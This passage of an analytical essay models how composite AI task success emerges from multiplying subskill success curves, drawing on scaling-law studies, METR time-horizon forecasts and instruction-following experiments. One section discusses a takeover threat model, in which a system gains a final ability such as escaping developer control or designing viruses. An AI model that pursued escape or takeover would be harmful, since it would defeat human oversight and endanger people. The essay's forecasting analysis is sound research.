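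Sigmoids have also worked for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the correct ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and measured its success on 1,000 held-out problems. They modelled the gain in success as a ceiling multiplied by 1/(1+(C_mid/C)^B), which is the logistic curve in log-compute with a scale of 1/B. They chose this formula because it gave more stable fits than a power law. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run when fitting. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000.

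Their ceilings depend on the training method as well as the task. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A forecaster also can't raise such a ceiling to the power k, because it is an average over many problems. A ceiling of 61% could mean the model always solves 61% of the problems and never solves the rest, or it could mean the model solves every problem 61% of the time.

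*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* shows that a good theoretical argument may not determine the shape either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) model reinforcement learning as a change in how often a system picks each of its reasoning strategies. From this one process they derive two local approximations, a sigmoid and a straight line, both in log-compute. The fitted curves predicted later training better for some training data and tests than for others. A linear trend must end before success reaches 100%, so a good linear fit gives a forecaster no information about the top of the curve.

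For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the most direct evidence favours the power-law-error curve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. They rejected a plain power law for accuracy because it can't reproduce the slow start of an S-shaped curve. The power-law-error curve's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible six-parameter formula, although each predicted better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The flexible formula matched the fitting data more closely but predicted slightly worse on average, so closeness of fit is a poor guide to which shape to extrapolate.

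The same study compared its power-law-error curve with a two-stage method that predicts a model's loss from compute, then uses a logistic curve to predict accuracy from loss. The two-stage method had an average error of 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the power-law-error curve. This result isn't evidence against a logistic curve in log-compute, because the logistic curve in the two-stage method is a function of loss.

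The size of the delay depends on the fitted exponents. The published columns for the two coefficients appear to be mislabelled, but they make sense if a runs from about 0.13 to 0.37, a range that agrees with the exponents Krajewski and colleagues fitted separately for model size and data. With a = 0.37, a curve takes 3.6 orders of magnitude of compute to rise from 10% to 90%, and a task made of ten such subskills would need about 500 times as much compute as a single subskill. With a = 0.13, the factor would be in the tens of millions. These figures are probably too high for a single subskill, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its average score can rise much more gradually than success on any one question.

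Evidence about single skills comes mostly from small experiments. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trained a small network on five skills. For each skill, the network had to find the three relevant bits in a 32-bit string and report whether their sum was odd or even. They solved a simplified model of this learning exactly and found that each skill's strength follows a logistic curve. After they calibrated the model on one skill, it predicted when the network would learn the others.

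The horizontal axis of that logistic curve is training time, not its logarithm, so the failure rate falls exponentially with time, faster than any power of time. If each skill starts at 1% of its full strength and strength is treated as the probability of success, requiring ten skills narrows the transition on a logarithmic time axis to 41% of its original width, and requiring a hundred narrows it to 30%. The normal curve steepens less than this. If real subskills improve like those of Nam and colleagues when a developer trains one model for longer, Barak's argument is stronger for longer training than the logistic curve in log-compute suggests.

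### Tasks without a stable curve

Some tasks have no stable curve to raise to the power k. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

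The product model could work more often than the 39% figure suggests. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against the model's loss and called a task predictable if a simple transformation of the loss made its curve a straight line. They put tasks whose scores followed a sigmoid in their "breakthrough" group because sigmoids are hard to extrapolate, but such a task could still serve as a subskill if somebody measured its whole rise. Tasks on which better models do worse are a more serious problem, because every shape in this section assumes steady improvement.

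The shape of the curve also depends on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Lourie and colleagues found that scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, even though the studies shared some training data. One difference was the number of answer choices. A forecaster should therefore measure subskills in the same format as the composite task.

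More recent work has not solved the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that carefully chosen scores make performance on such tasks less irregular, but not regular. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) moves away from fixed formulas, citing the many ways performance changes with scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps the sigmoid but adds a floor, where accuracy stays flat until an emergence point, and a ceiling below 100%. The extra parameters help a formula fit more kinds of data, but a forecaster then has to estimate more quantities from the same few models.

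### Scores near 100%

All four shapes agree at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in the hundredfold example. The next table shows what they predict at 10^25.

| Subskill curve | One subskill | Ten subskills | A hundred subskills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.5% | 95% | 59% |
| Logistic | 98.8% | 88% | 29% |
| Power-law-error | 97.8% | 80% | 11% |
| Power of log-compute, b = 2 | 94.7% | 58% | 0.4% |

On a subskill test of 200 questions, these predictions correspond to about 1, 2, 4 and 11 failures. The test can distinguish the power of log-compute from the other three curves, but it cannot tell those three apart. Distinguishing the logistic curve from either of its neighbours takes roughly a thousand independent attempts, and even then, errors in 2% of the answer key would hide the difference. Yet across these three curves, predicted success on a hundred-part task ranges from 11% to 59%.

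Scores in the middle of the range can distinguish the power-law-error curve from the other two. At 10^23 FLOP, the power-law-error curve is at 61%, while the logistic and normal curves are at 50%. A test with a few hundred questions would show that difference, provided that the points at 10% and 90% are accurate and the questions are about equally hard. Below 90%, the logistic and normal curves are too close together for a test of ordinary size to distinguish them.

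The published fits provide little evidence about the region above that. In the study by Krajewski and colleagues, the ratio of absolute to relative errors implies that the large models held out for testing scored about 93% on one benchmark and no more than about 81% on the other eleven. The best training method in the study by Khatri and colleagues had a ceiling of 61%. Neither study can show how the failure rate falls as subskill accuracy rises from 98% to 99.9%, the range where most of the increase in success on a hundred-part task occurs.

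Formulas that fit the data similarly can also give very different predictions beyond it. Bu and colleagues fitted HellaSwag accuracy with a sigmoid and with a power law for the log-odds of success, with similar results. If the power law's exponent is negative, accuracy levels off below 100%, so a task needing many such subskills would stay near zero at any scale. If the exponent is positive, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power of compute, and the task's success curve would keep getting steeper as k grew. This similarity is enough for predicting HellaSwag itself, but not for predicting a product of many such curves.

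### A rule for choosing

1. Find the range of subskill success that matters, which runs from 0.1^(1/k) to 0.9^(1/k). For five subskills this is 63% to 98%, and for a hundred it is 97.7% to 99.9%.
2. If measurements cover that range, correct them for guessing and wrong answer keys and raise them to the power k. No formula is necessary.
3. If the measurements stop short of it, draw the log-minus-log plot for the subskill and look at its upper end, where success is highest. Use the power-law-error curve if the plot is straight and the logistic curve if it bends downwards and then straightens. Use the normal curve only if the plot keeps bending downwards well above 90%. If the plot flattens out, assume a ceiling or very slow improvement, and predict no steepening. If scores rise and fall with scale, make no prediction.
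4. If the plot can't decide, calculate the result with both the logistic and the power-law-error curve and report both. For ten hundredfold subskills, this gives a delay of 16 to 31 times as much compute and a transition between 0% and 27% narrower. Add a version with a ceiling if nobody has seen the subskill exceed 99%.

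## Combining subskills that arrive at different times

Subskills rarely develop at the same time. A system may write reliable code long before it can judge which experiment is worth running, and a research project needs both. When the midpoints of the subskills' success curves differ, the number of subskills matters much less, because the latest one largely determines the timing and shape of the composite curve.

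### The effective number of subskills

Give every subskill a logistic curve with the same scale but its own midpoint m_i. The negative log of composite success is then a sum over the subskills:

-ln P = Σ ln(1+e^(m_i-x))

Once a subskill is reliable, e^(m_i-x) is small, and ln(1+u) is close to u when u is small. In the upper part of the composite curve, therefore:

-ln P ≈ Σ e^(m_i-x) = e^(m_max-x) × Σ e^(m_i-m_max)

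Here m_max is the latest midpoint. For n equal subskills that all arrive at m_max, the same approximation gives n × e^(m_max-x). The two expressions match when n = Σ e^(m_i-m_max), and this sum is the *effective number of subskills*. The latest subskill adds 1 to it. A subskill that arrived one unit of x earlier adds 0.37, two units earlier adds 0.14, and five units earlier adds less than 0.01.

If the midpoints are equally spaced, these contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum. With gaps of two units, the sum is 1 + 0.135 + 0.018 + … = 1.16, however many subskills the task needs. The table converts the gaps to compute for hundredfold subskills, whose success rates rise from 10% to 90% as compute increases a hundredfold.

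| Gap between neighbouring midpoints | Same gap in compute | Effective number, 10 subskills | Effective number, unlimited subskills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 units | 1.1 times | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 units | 1.7 times | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 unit | 2.9 times | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 units | 8.1 times | 1.16 | 1.16 |

When subskills arrive two units apart, most of the extra delay and steepening seen with simultaneous arrival disappears. Even with an endless series of subskills, the composite reaches 50% just 0.25 units after the last subskill does. Its transition width is 3.88 units, compared with 4.39 for a single subskill and a minimum of 3.08 for subskills that arrive together.

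The first two rows below each combine three subskills that are each hundredfold. In the first row, all three have their midpoints at 10^23 FLOP. In the second, one has its midpoint at 10^25 FLOP instead.

| | 10% success | 50% success | 90% success | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three together | 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.58 |
| Two, then one a hundredfold later | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.92 |
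| The late subskill alone | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.00 |

The late subskill raises the compute needed for 50% success about 26-fold, and the composite curve nearly matches that subskill's curve. A forecaster who counted three subskills but ignored their midpoints would predict success far too early and a somewhat too steep rise.

At any level of compute where all the subskills are fairly reliable, dividing the sum of their failure odds by the largest of those odds gives an estimate of the effective number, without fitting midpoints. If four subskills fail 10%, 2%, 1% and 1% of the time, their failure odds are 0.111, 0.020, 0.010 and 0.010, and the effective number is 1.37. The composite task succeeds 86% of the time. Halving the failures of the worst subskill would raise that to 91%, while making the other three perfect would raise it only to 90%.

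For subskills with power-law-error curves and a shared exponent, a similar rule holds over the whole curve. Their coefficients c_i add, so the effective number is the sum of the coefficients divided by the largest. The failure rates of these subskills fall more slowly as compute grows, so early subskills add more to the effective number. For hundredfold subskills at eightfold gaps in compute, it is 1.33 instead of 1.16.

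The approximation fails at the bottom of the curve, where early subskills still fail often. For logistic subskills, the log-log slope of the composite (per unit of x) is the sum of (1-F_i), which is the average number of subskills that fail per attempt. Far below all the midpoints, every subskill fails almost every time, so the slope is close to k. In the example with one late subskill, the slope is 2.7 at 10^22 FLOP, where the task succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. By 10^24 FLOP, success has reached 8% and the slope has fallen to 1.1, close to the slope for a single subskill.

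### Subskills that improve at different speeds

Subskills can also differ in how gradually they improve. Suppose two subskills both reach 50% at 10^23 FLOP, but climbing from 10% to 90% takes a hundredfold increase in compute for one and a ten-thousandfold increase for the other. A task that needs both takes a 360-fold increase to make the same climb, so its curve is steeper than the slower subskill's and shallower than the faster one's. At 10^25 FLOP, the slower subskill fails 10% of the time and the faster one 1.2%, so the slower one causes nearly all the task's failures.

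The theorem by Hu and colleagues on multi-step tasks shows how the slowest step takes over when the steps have power-law-error curves. Let step i succeed with probability exp(-c_i N^(-α_i)), where N is the number of parameters in the model and α_i is the step's own exponent. On the log-minus-log plot, the height of the composite curve is:

ln(-ln P) = ln(Σ c_i N^(-α_i))

As ln N increases, this height falls at a rate equal to a weighted average of the exponents. Each step is weighted by its share of the total loss, to which step i contributes c_i N^(-α_i). Losses with larger exponents shrink faster, so the weight shifts towards the slowest step and the average falls towards the smallest exponent. The plot therefore flattens as models grow, which Hu and colleagues call "sub-scaling law growth".

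The proof takes the second derivative of the height and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that it cannot be negative. The resulting expression is the weighted variance of the exponents, so it is zero only when all the steps improve at the same speed.

The slowdown can substantially increase the compute needed for a high success rate. For example, two steps might have exponents of 0.6 and 0.3 in compute and equal losses at the point where the composite task succeeds 10% of the time. From that point, the composite curve initially falls on the plot at a rate of 0.45. A forecaster who extended that straight line would expect 90% success after a 950-fold increase in compute, but the task would actually need a 3,800-fold increase because the slower step causes most of the remaining failures.

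The theorem is evidence against multi-step reasoning as a cause of accelerating growth only if each step follows a straight line on the plot. With logistic steps, the downward bend of each step opposes the upward bend from their different speeds, so the composite curve can bend either way. For the hundredfold and ten-thousandfold pair above, growth speeds up until composite success passes about 50% and then slows.

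### A product of curves in calendar time

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used a product of staggered S-curves to challenge a well-known forecast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises each system by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues argued that a series of technologies, each of which levels off, could produce the same growth and then a plateau.

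Their theorem concerns the function

f(x) = σ(x-α) × σ(x-2α) × … × σ(x-kα)

where σ is the logistic curve, x is time, and the gap α between neighbouring midpoints is at least 2. They proved bounds for three periods:

- Before time 0, f stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential that grows as e^(kx).
- Between time 0 and the last midpoint, f behaves roughly like exp(-(α/2)(k-x/α)²).
- After the last midpoint, f lies between 1/4 and 1.

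The geometric series behind the effective number of subskills also appears in their proof. When the gap is at least 2, the curves are far enough apart that their overlaps together contribute at most a constant factor.

In the middle period, the logarithm of f grows at a rate of k-x/α, roughly the number of technologies yet to arrive. Each arrival lowers the growth rate by one, so f bends downwards throughout this period on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. METR's data showed no such bend. A straight line on that graph had an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The theorem could match the data only if the world were still in the first period or new technologies kept joining the product. The final plateau follows from the assumption that k is finite.

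Ge and colleagues modelled the horizon in their data as a constant times the system's base ability times (1 + a reasoning bonus), where base ability and the bonus each follow an S-curve in the release date. The bonus applies only to systems that developers trained to reason step by step before answering, a practice that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Because of the "1 +", a system without reasoning still has a positive horizon, whereas a missing subskill in a composite task reduces success to zero.

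The model was fitted to results on 170 tasks from the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Exponentials and flexible curves (splines) were also tried for the two factors, as was a single S-curve for the horizon as a whole.

| Curve | Mean squared error in the horizon | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | horizons |
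| Two factors, S-curves | 204 | passes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | logarithms of horizons |
| Two factors, splines | 512 | passes and failures on tasks |
| Two factors, exponentials | 2,875 | passes and failures on tasks |

These errors are weak evidence about which curve is right. The single S-curve has the smallest error partly because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error. METR minimised the error in the logarithm, which gives early systems with very short horizons as much influence as recent ones. The two-factor exponential model in the last row is the same as METR's exponential when it has no reasoning bonus, so it could never fit worse if both were fitted to the same target. Its error here is more than eight times as large, which shows how much the choice of target matters.

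Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that the assumption of multiplying technologies still needs validation. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

The fits give dates that can be checked against later measurements. The single S-curve reaches its inflection point, where the horizon grows fastest, on 6 June 2025. In the two-factor model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The two-factor projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

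### What METR measured afterwards

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve is above half its ceiling after its inflection point. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months after the inflection date. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's horizon, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours.

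*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but even the lower bound is above the ceiling. The list of systems in the preprint by Ge and colleagues stops just before Opus 4.5, although METR had added that model to its page in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint.

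The two-factor model took longer to test. A horizon that doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level would have reached just under 7 hours in July 2026, when the projected slowdown was due to begin. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A work week is about six times the 7 hours at which the slowdown should have begun.

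The later horizons were measured on different tasks. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, from the 170 that Ge and colleagues used, and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May 2026 that suite was also too easy, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks. These changes make the exact growth rate uncertain, but they are unlikely to hide a plateau at 7 or even 15 hours.

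Equal ratios of time may not represent equal progress, however. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors made their first gains in the range where progress was easier. This may explain some of the growth that Ge and colleagues attribute to reasoning. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

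Progress inside companies also looks slower than METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), estimates based on METR's horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. A plateau could appear first in ordinary work, which is messier than METR's tasks.

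None of this tests the product model, because Ge and colleagues multiply levels of capability in calendar time, and a horizon can grow without limit while a success probability cannot exceed 1. Their account also allows for continued growth, since another technology can be added to the product. They say that new breakthroughs would sustain the exponential, so the later measurements rule out only the particular plateau they fitted.

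### When one skill is missing

The arithmetic of a late subskill also bears on an argument about danger. Suppose a task needs ten subskills and the product of the other nine success rates is Q. If the last subskill improves from p0 to p1 while the others stay the same, composite success rises by:

(p1 - p0) × Q

The table shows the effect of raising the last subskill from 5% to 95%.

| Success on each of the other nine | Composite before | Composite after | Gain in percentage points |
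|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.19% | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.7% | 12.8% | 12 |
| 95% | 3.2% | 59.9% | 57 |
| 99% | 4.6% | 86.8% | 82 |

The success rate grows 19-fold in every row, but the absolute increase is barely noticeable in the top row and greatly improves the system's performance in the bottom row.

People who expect AI to become dangerous with little warning apply this reasoning to abilities such as escaping a developer's control, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. A system that has all but one of the abilities it needs for a takeover may be harmless, and gaining the last one could make it dangerous. If the last ability arrives years after the others, researchers have time to study the others separately. But the others would keep improving in that time, which moves the system down the table and makes the eventual jump larger.

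The formula supports the claim about the size of the jump but not the claim about its speed, because it doesn't specify how long the last subskill takes to go from p0 to p1. If that subskill improves gradually with compute, success on the composite task rises at nearly the same pace. In the three-subskill example, one subskill's late arrival made the rise less steep, spreading it over 1.92 orders of magnitude of compute instead of the 1.58 it took when all three arrived together.

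Computer chess shows that such a climb can be slow enough to leave plenty of time to notice, even though it is a favourite example of steady progress producing sudden change. Chess engines gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Under the Elo formula, expected score is a logistic function of the rating difference, and raising it from 10% to 90% takes 763 points, or about 15 years at that rate. People who use the example say the actual reversal between grandmasters and computers took about ten years.

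Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly. In the product model, a person can supply the missing subskill. If the person succeeds at it 95% of the time and the system does equally well on each of the other nine, the pair succeeds 60% of the time. When the system learns the last subskill equally well, its success rate without help jumps from 3% to 60%, but the pair's doesn't change. The objection is strong for economic output but weaker for a takeover, since few people would knowingly supply the missing subskill.

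In the same year, the research group AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a discontinuity in AI progress and found none convincing enough to put the chance of one above the low base rate for all technologies.

A sudden jump is more plausible when a discovery supplies the last subskill. A new training method or an outside tool can raise that subskill's success rate from p0 to p1 with little extra compute, and composite success then rises by (p1 - p0) × Q at once. The old system's compute curve does not predict this jump, because the discovery replaces that curve.

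Even so, a discovery may only start a gradual climb. Step-by-step reasoning is a recent example. In the two-factor fit by Ge and colleagues, its contribution grows fastest 21 months after o1-preview came out. That fit has since failed as a forecast, so the date is unreliable, but developers did keep improving reasoning long after they introduced it. A forecast therefore depends on how much of the subskill arrives in the first usable version.

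Judgement may be a late-arriving subskill in AI research. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same systems were much stronger at coding. If designing a useful evaluation requires both skills, better coding adds almost nothing until judgement improves, and each improvement in judgement then has a large effect.

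Judgement is also hard to monitor. Repeated sampling can detect a success rate of one in 100,000 on tasks that a computer can check, but nobody will read 100,000 research proposals. The success rate could therefore rise gradually from 0.001% to 1% without anyone noticing, and the later climb would look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

### From compute to years

To convert a width into calendar time, divide it by the yearly growth of compute in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has estimated that compute for frontier language models grew about fivefold a year after 2020. That is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. If this rate continues, hundredfold subskills give these times:

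| Task | From 1% to 10% success | From 10% to 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| One subskill | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Three that arrive together | 0.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Three, one of them a hundredfold later | 1.1 years | 2.8 years |
| Ten that arrive together | 0.5 years | 2.1 years |

Requiring ten simultaneous subskills instead of one shortens the main climb by about nine months and the earlier rise from 1% to 10% by about a year. A developer who tests a system annually could see 1% success at one test and well over 10% at the next, even though every subskill improved smoothly.

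The growth rate matters as much as the number of subskills. If compute grew only threefold a year, the main climb would take 4.2 years for one subskill and 3.0 for ten. If compute grew fivefold and better training methods also tripled the effectiveness of each FLOP every year, the climb would take 1.7 years for one and 1.2 for ten. These times are proportional to the assumed width of the subskill curve, so they would halve if each subskill needed only a tenfold increase in compute.

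## Counting subskills and testing whether they multiply

The calculations so far take k as given, but the number of subskills in a task depends on how it is divided. Anyone can describe a step that succeeds with probability p as m smaller steps that each succeed with probability p^(1/m), without changing the task. For example, a ten-step task with 80% success per step can also be described as a twenty-step task with 89.4% success per step. Both descriptions give a 10.7% success rate for the whole task.

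The number k is therefore meaningful only when paired with the success curve of the unit it counts. If a forecaster measures 80% success on each of ten whole steps but counts them as twenty half-steps, she will predict 0.8^20 = 1.2%, about a ninth of the correct 0.8^10 = 10.7%.

The assumed curve shape must also apply to the unit being counted, and any claim about how much k steepens a curve must state that unit. If whole steps follow logistic curves, the transition for a ten-step task is 73% as wide as for one step. If half-steps follow them instead, each whole step follows a squared logistic curve, and the ten-step transition is 85% as wide as for one step.

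### Units that people can count

| Unit | What fixes the count | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | the notation of the answer | a computer can score each one | carrying links neighbouring digits |
| Instructions | the prompt | each can be tested alone | they differ in difficulty and can conflict |
| Tool calls | usually the system's own route | logs record them automatically | a better system may need fewer |
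| Milestones | whoever designs the evaluation | they mark progress that people care about | weak systems rarely reach the late ones |

Digits are the easiest unit to score but also the most arbitrary, since the number 1,000 has four digits in decimal and ten in binary.

Tool calls work well as a count of subskills when the task itself fixes their number. In one such task, from *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), the system follows a hidden chain of nodes and must inspect each one to reveal the next. Even there, one call requires several abilities. Across Mittal's tasks, 21% of runs included a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, so a step requires correct formatting as well as a correct decision.

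When a task is divided into successive milestones, the chance of completing it is exactly the product of the chances of reaching each milestone given that the earlier ones were reached. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) uses this product for a robot task. The conditional chances are hard to measure because a run that fails at step two provides no evidence about step three. Wang's AI agents spent 123 rounds improving a simulated robot that had to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about fifteen steps. The robot never succeeded, and in the last twenty rounds it failed at finding the shelf in three of the four test scenes and at grasping in the fourth, so the later steps went almost untested.

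Instructions are the best unit for testing whether subskill success rates multiply, because a researcher can present the same instruction alone or with others and have a program check whether the system followed it. Milestones are better for forecasting long projects, if testers can start the system partway through a project.

### Dividing a job into subskills

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, tried to count the parts of a whole job. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists 17 tasks and 18 skills for computer programmers. They split each skill into a decision-level subskill, such as choosing an algorithm, and an action-level subskill, such as writing the code, for a total of 36 subskills. They used GPT-4o to make the split, and it classified only nine of the 18 skills as having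 two parts that could be tested separately. For the other nine, they assigned all the difficulty to one part, so only 27 subskills have any difficulty.

The job thus has a k of 17, 18, 27 or 36. If we assume 95% success per unit, whatever the unit, the predicted success rate is 42% for 17 units and 16% for 36.

When they split a skill, the error rates of the parts add up to the error rate of the whole, so multiplying the parts' success rates doesn't give the success rate of the whole. For example, they rate the difficulty of programming at 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide it into 0.28 for decisions and 0.42 for actions. In their model, an average person's error rate is 0.78 times the difficulty, so the person succeeds at the undivided skill 45% of the time. Multiplying the success rates of the two parts would give 53%.

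This causes no contradiction in their own calculations, because they don't multiply subskills. In their main example, a worker succeeds at the job if the weighted average error is at most 45%, so strong writing can make up for weak mathematics. Under this kind of rule, adding subskills of average difficulty doesn't delay success, but it does make success rise more steeply with ability, because random variation averages out. The width of the rise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of subskills. They get a product only under a stricter rule they also analyse, which requires every subskill's error to stay below the threshold.

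They also used BIG-bench Lite, a set of 24 tasks, but treated each task as one skill. They had GPT-4o rate each task's difficulty, and fitted straight lines relating difficulty to accuracy for people and for Google's PaLM model. The benchmark therefore gave them estimates of ability, but not the number of subskills in each task.

### The test

Testing the product model involves measuring an AI system's success rate p on a single subskill, then varying the number of required subskills, k, while keeping the system fixed. Under the model, the composite success rate is P = p^k, so a graph of ln(-ln P) against ln k should be a straight line with a slope of 1 that passes through the measured single-subskill value at k = 1. If the line has the right slope but lies too high, combining subskills makes each one less reliable by an amount that doesn't depend on k.

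If the slope s differs from 1, -ln P grows as k^s, so k subskills lower success as much as k^s independent ones would. A slope above 1 suggests that each subskill becomes less reliable as more are required, or that the researcher added the easy subskills first. A slope below 1 suggests that failures cluster on the same attempts, or that the system corrects more of its errors on longer tasks. Opposite effects can cancel, so a slope of 1 doesn't prove independence.

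The left end of the line is hard to measure precisely. If a system passes 95% of about 200 single-subskill tests, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, which shifts that point's height by about 0.3. For a line drawn from k = 1 to k = 10, this error alone gives the slope a standard error of 0.13.

### Several instructions in one prompt

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, ran the most direct version of this test. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep, and added between one and ten compatible instructions to each, such as "use exactly two bullet points". A program checked whether each instruction was followed. The next table compares the measured success rates with two predictions, each calculated by raising a per-instruction success rate to the tenth power. The first uses the rate for an instruction given alone, and the second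 uses the average rate per instruction in prompts that contained ten.

| Model | One instruction | Predicted for ten from lone rate | Measured for ten | Predicted from rate within prompts of ten | Slope, k = 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 48% | 48% | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 60% | 38% | 43% | 1.28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 98% | 82% | 64% | 66% | 1.34 |
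| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 21% | 20% | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 66% | 19% | 25% | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 60% | 2% | 6% | 1.88 |

Three of these models followed a single instruction 95% of the time, so the product model predicts 60% for each, but they scored 48%, 38% and 2%. Every slope is above 1, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance.

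This is mostly because each instruction becomes harder to follow when the prompt contains others. GPT-4o's success rate per instruction fell from 94% when it was given one instruction to 85% when it was given ten. Harada and colleagues predicted how often a model would follow all ten by multiplying the success rates of the instructions in each prompt. Using rates measured alone, the prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average across six models. Using rates measured in prompts of ten, it was off by 2 points. Failures on different instructions within a prompt were therefore close to independent, but the rates to multiply were those measured with the other instructions present.

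A forecaster can't use this to predict composite success from separate tests, because the accurate version needs results from prompts with ten instructions. Extrapolating from shorter prompts is less accurate. A logistic regression fitted to prompts with up to five instructions was off by 15 points at ten instructions, compared with 3 points when fitted to prompts with up to nine.

The choice of grader can hide the effect. Harada and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge whether responses followed all the instructions. The program passed 57% of responses to five instructions and 21% of responses to ten, a slope of 1.48. GPT-4o passed 82% and 66%, a slope of 1.04, so anyone who relied on its judgments would have concluded that the product model worked.

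A companion test added up to six style rules to Python problems. GPT-4o followed all six 68% of the time, close to the 65% predicted from its success rate on single rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 1% of the time, against a prediction of 78%. One rule accounts for much of the shortfall. Claude kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when all six applied. Another rule required a copy of a software licence, which may have contained long lines. Whatever the cause, a conflict between particular subskills can matter more than the number of subskills.

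Other work on instruction following describes a multiplicative decline without testing it this closely. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most leading models scored below 50% on coding tasks with three or more instructions. The product model predicts a score below 50% on three instructions only for models that follow a single instruction less than 79% of the time. A model that follows a single instruction 89% of the time should follow all three 70% of the time. When models wrote the code in one turn, they followed the first instruction best, so a subskill's success rate also depends on its position.

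With hundreds of subskills, composite success becomes too rare to measure. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the best of 20 models reached 68% accuracy when asked to include 500 keywords in a business report. If each keyword independently has a 68% chance of being included, the chance of including all 500 is effectively zero. The share of keywords included is still informative, but results go out of date quickly. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeats the test and reports a tenfold improvement within a year.

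### Unrelated questions in one prompt

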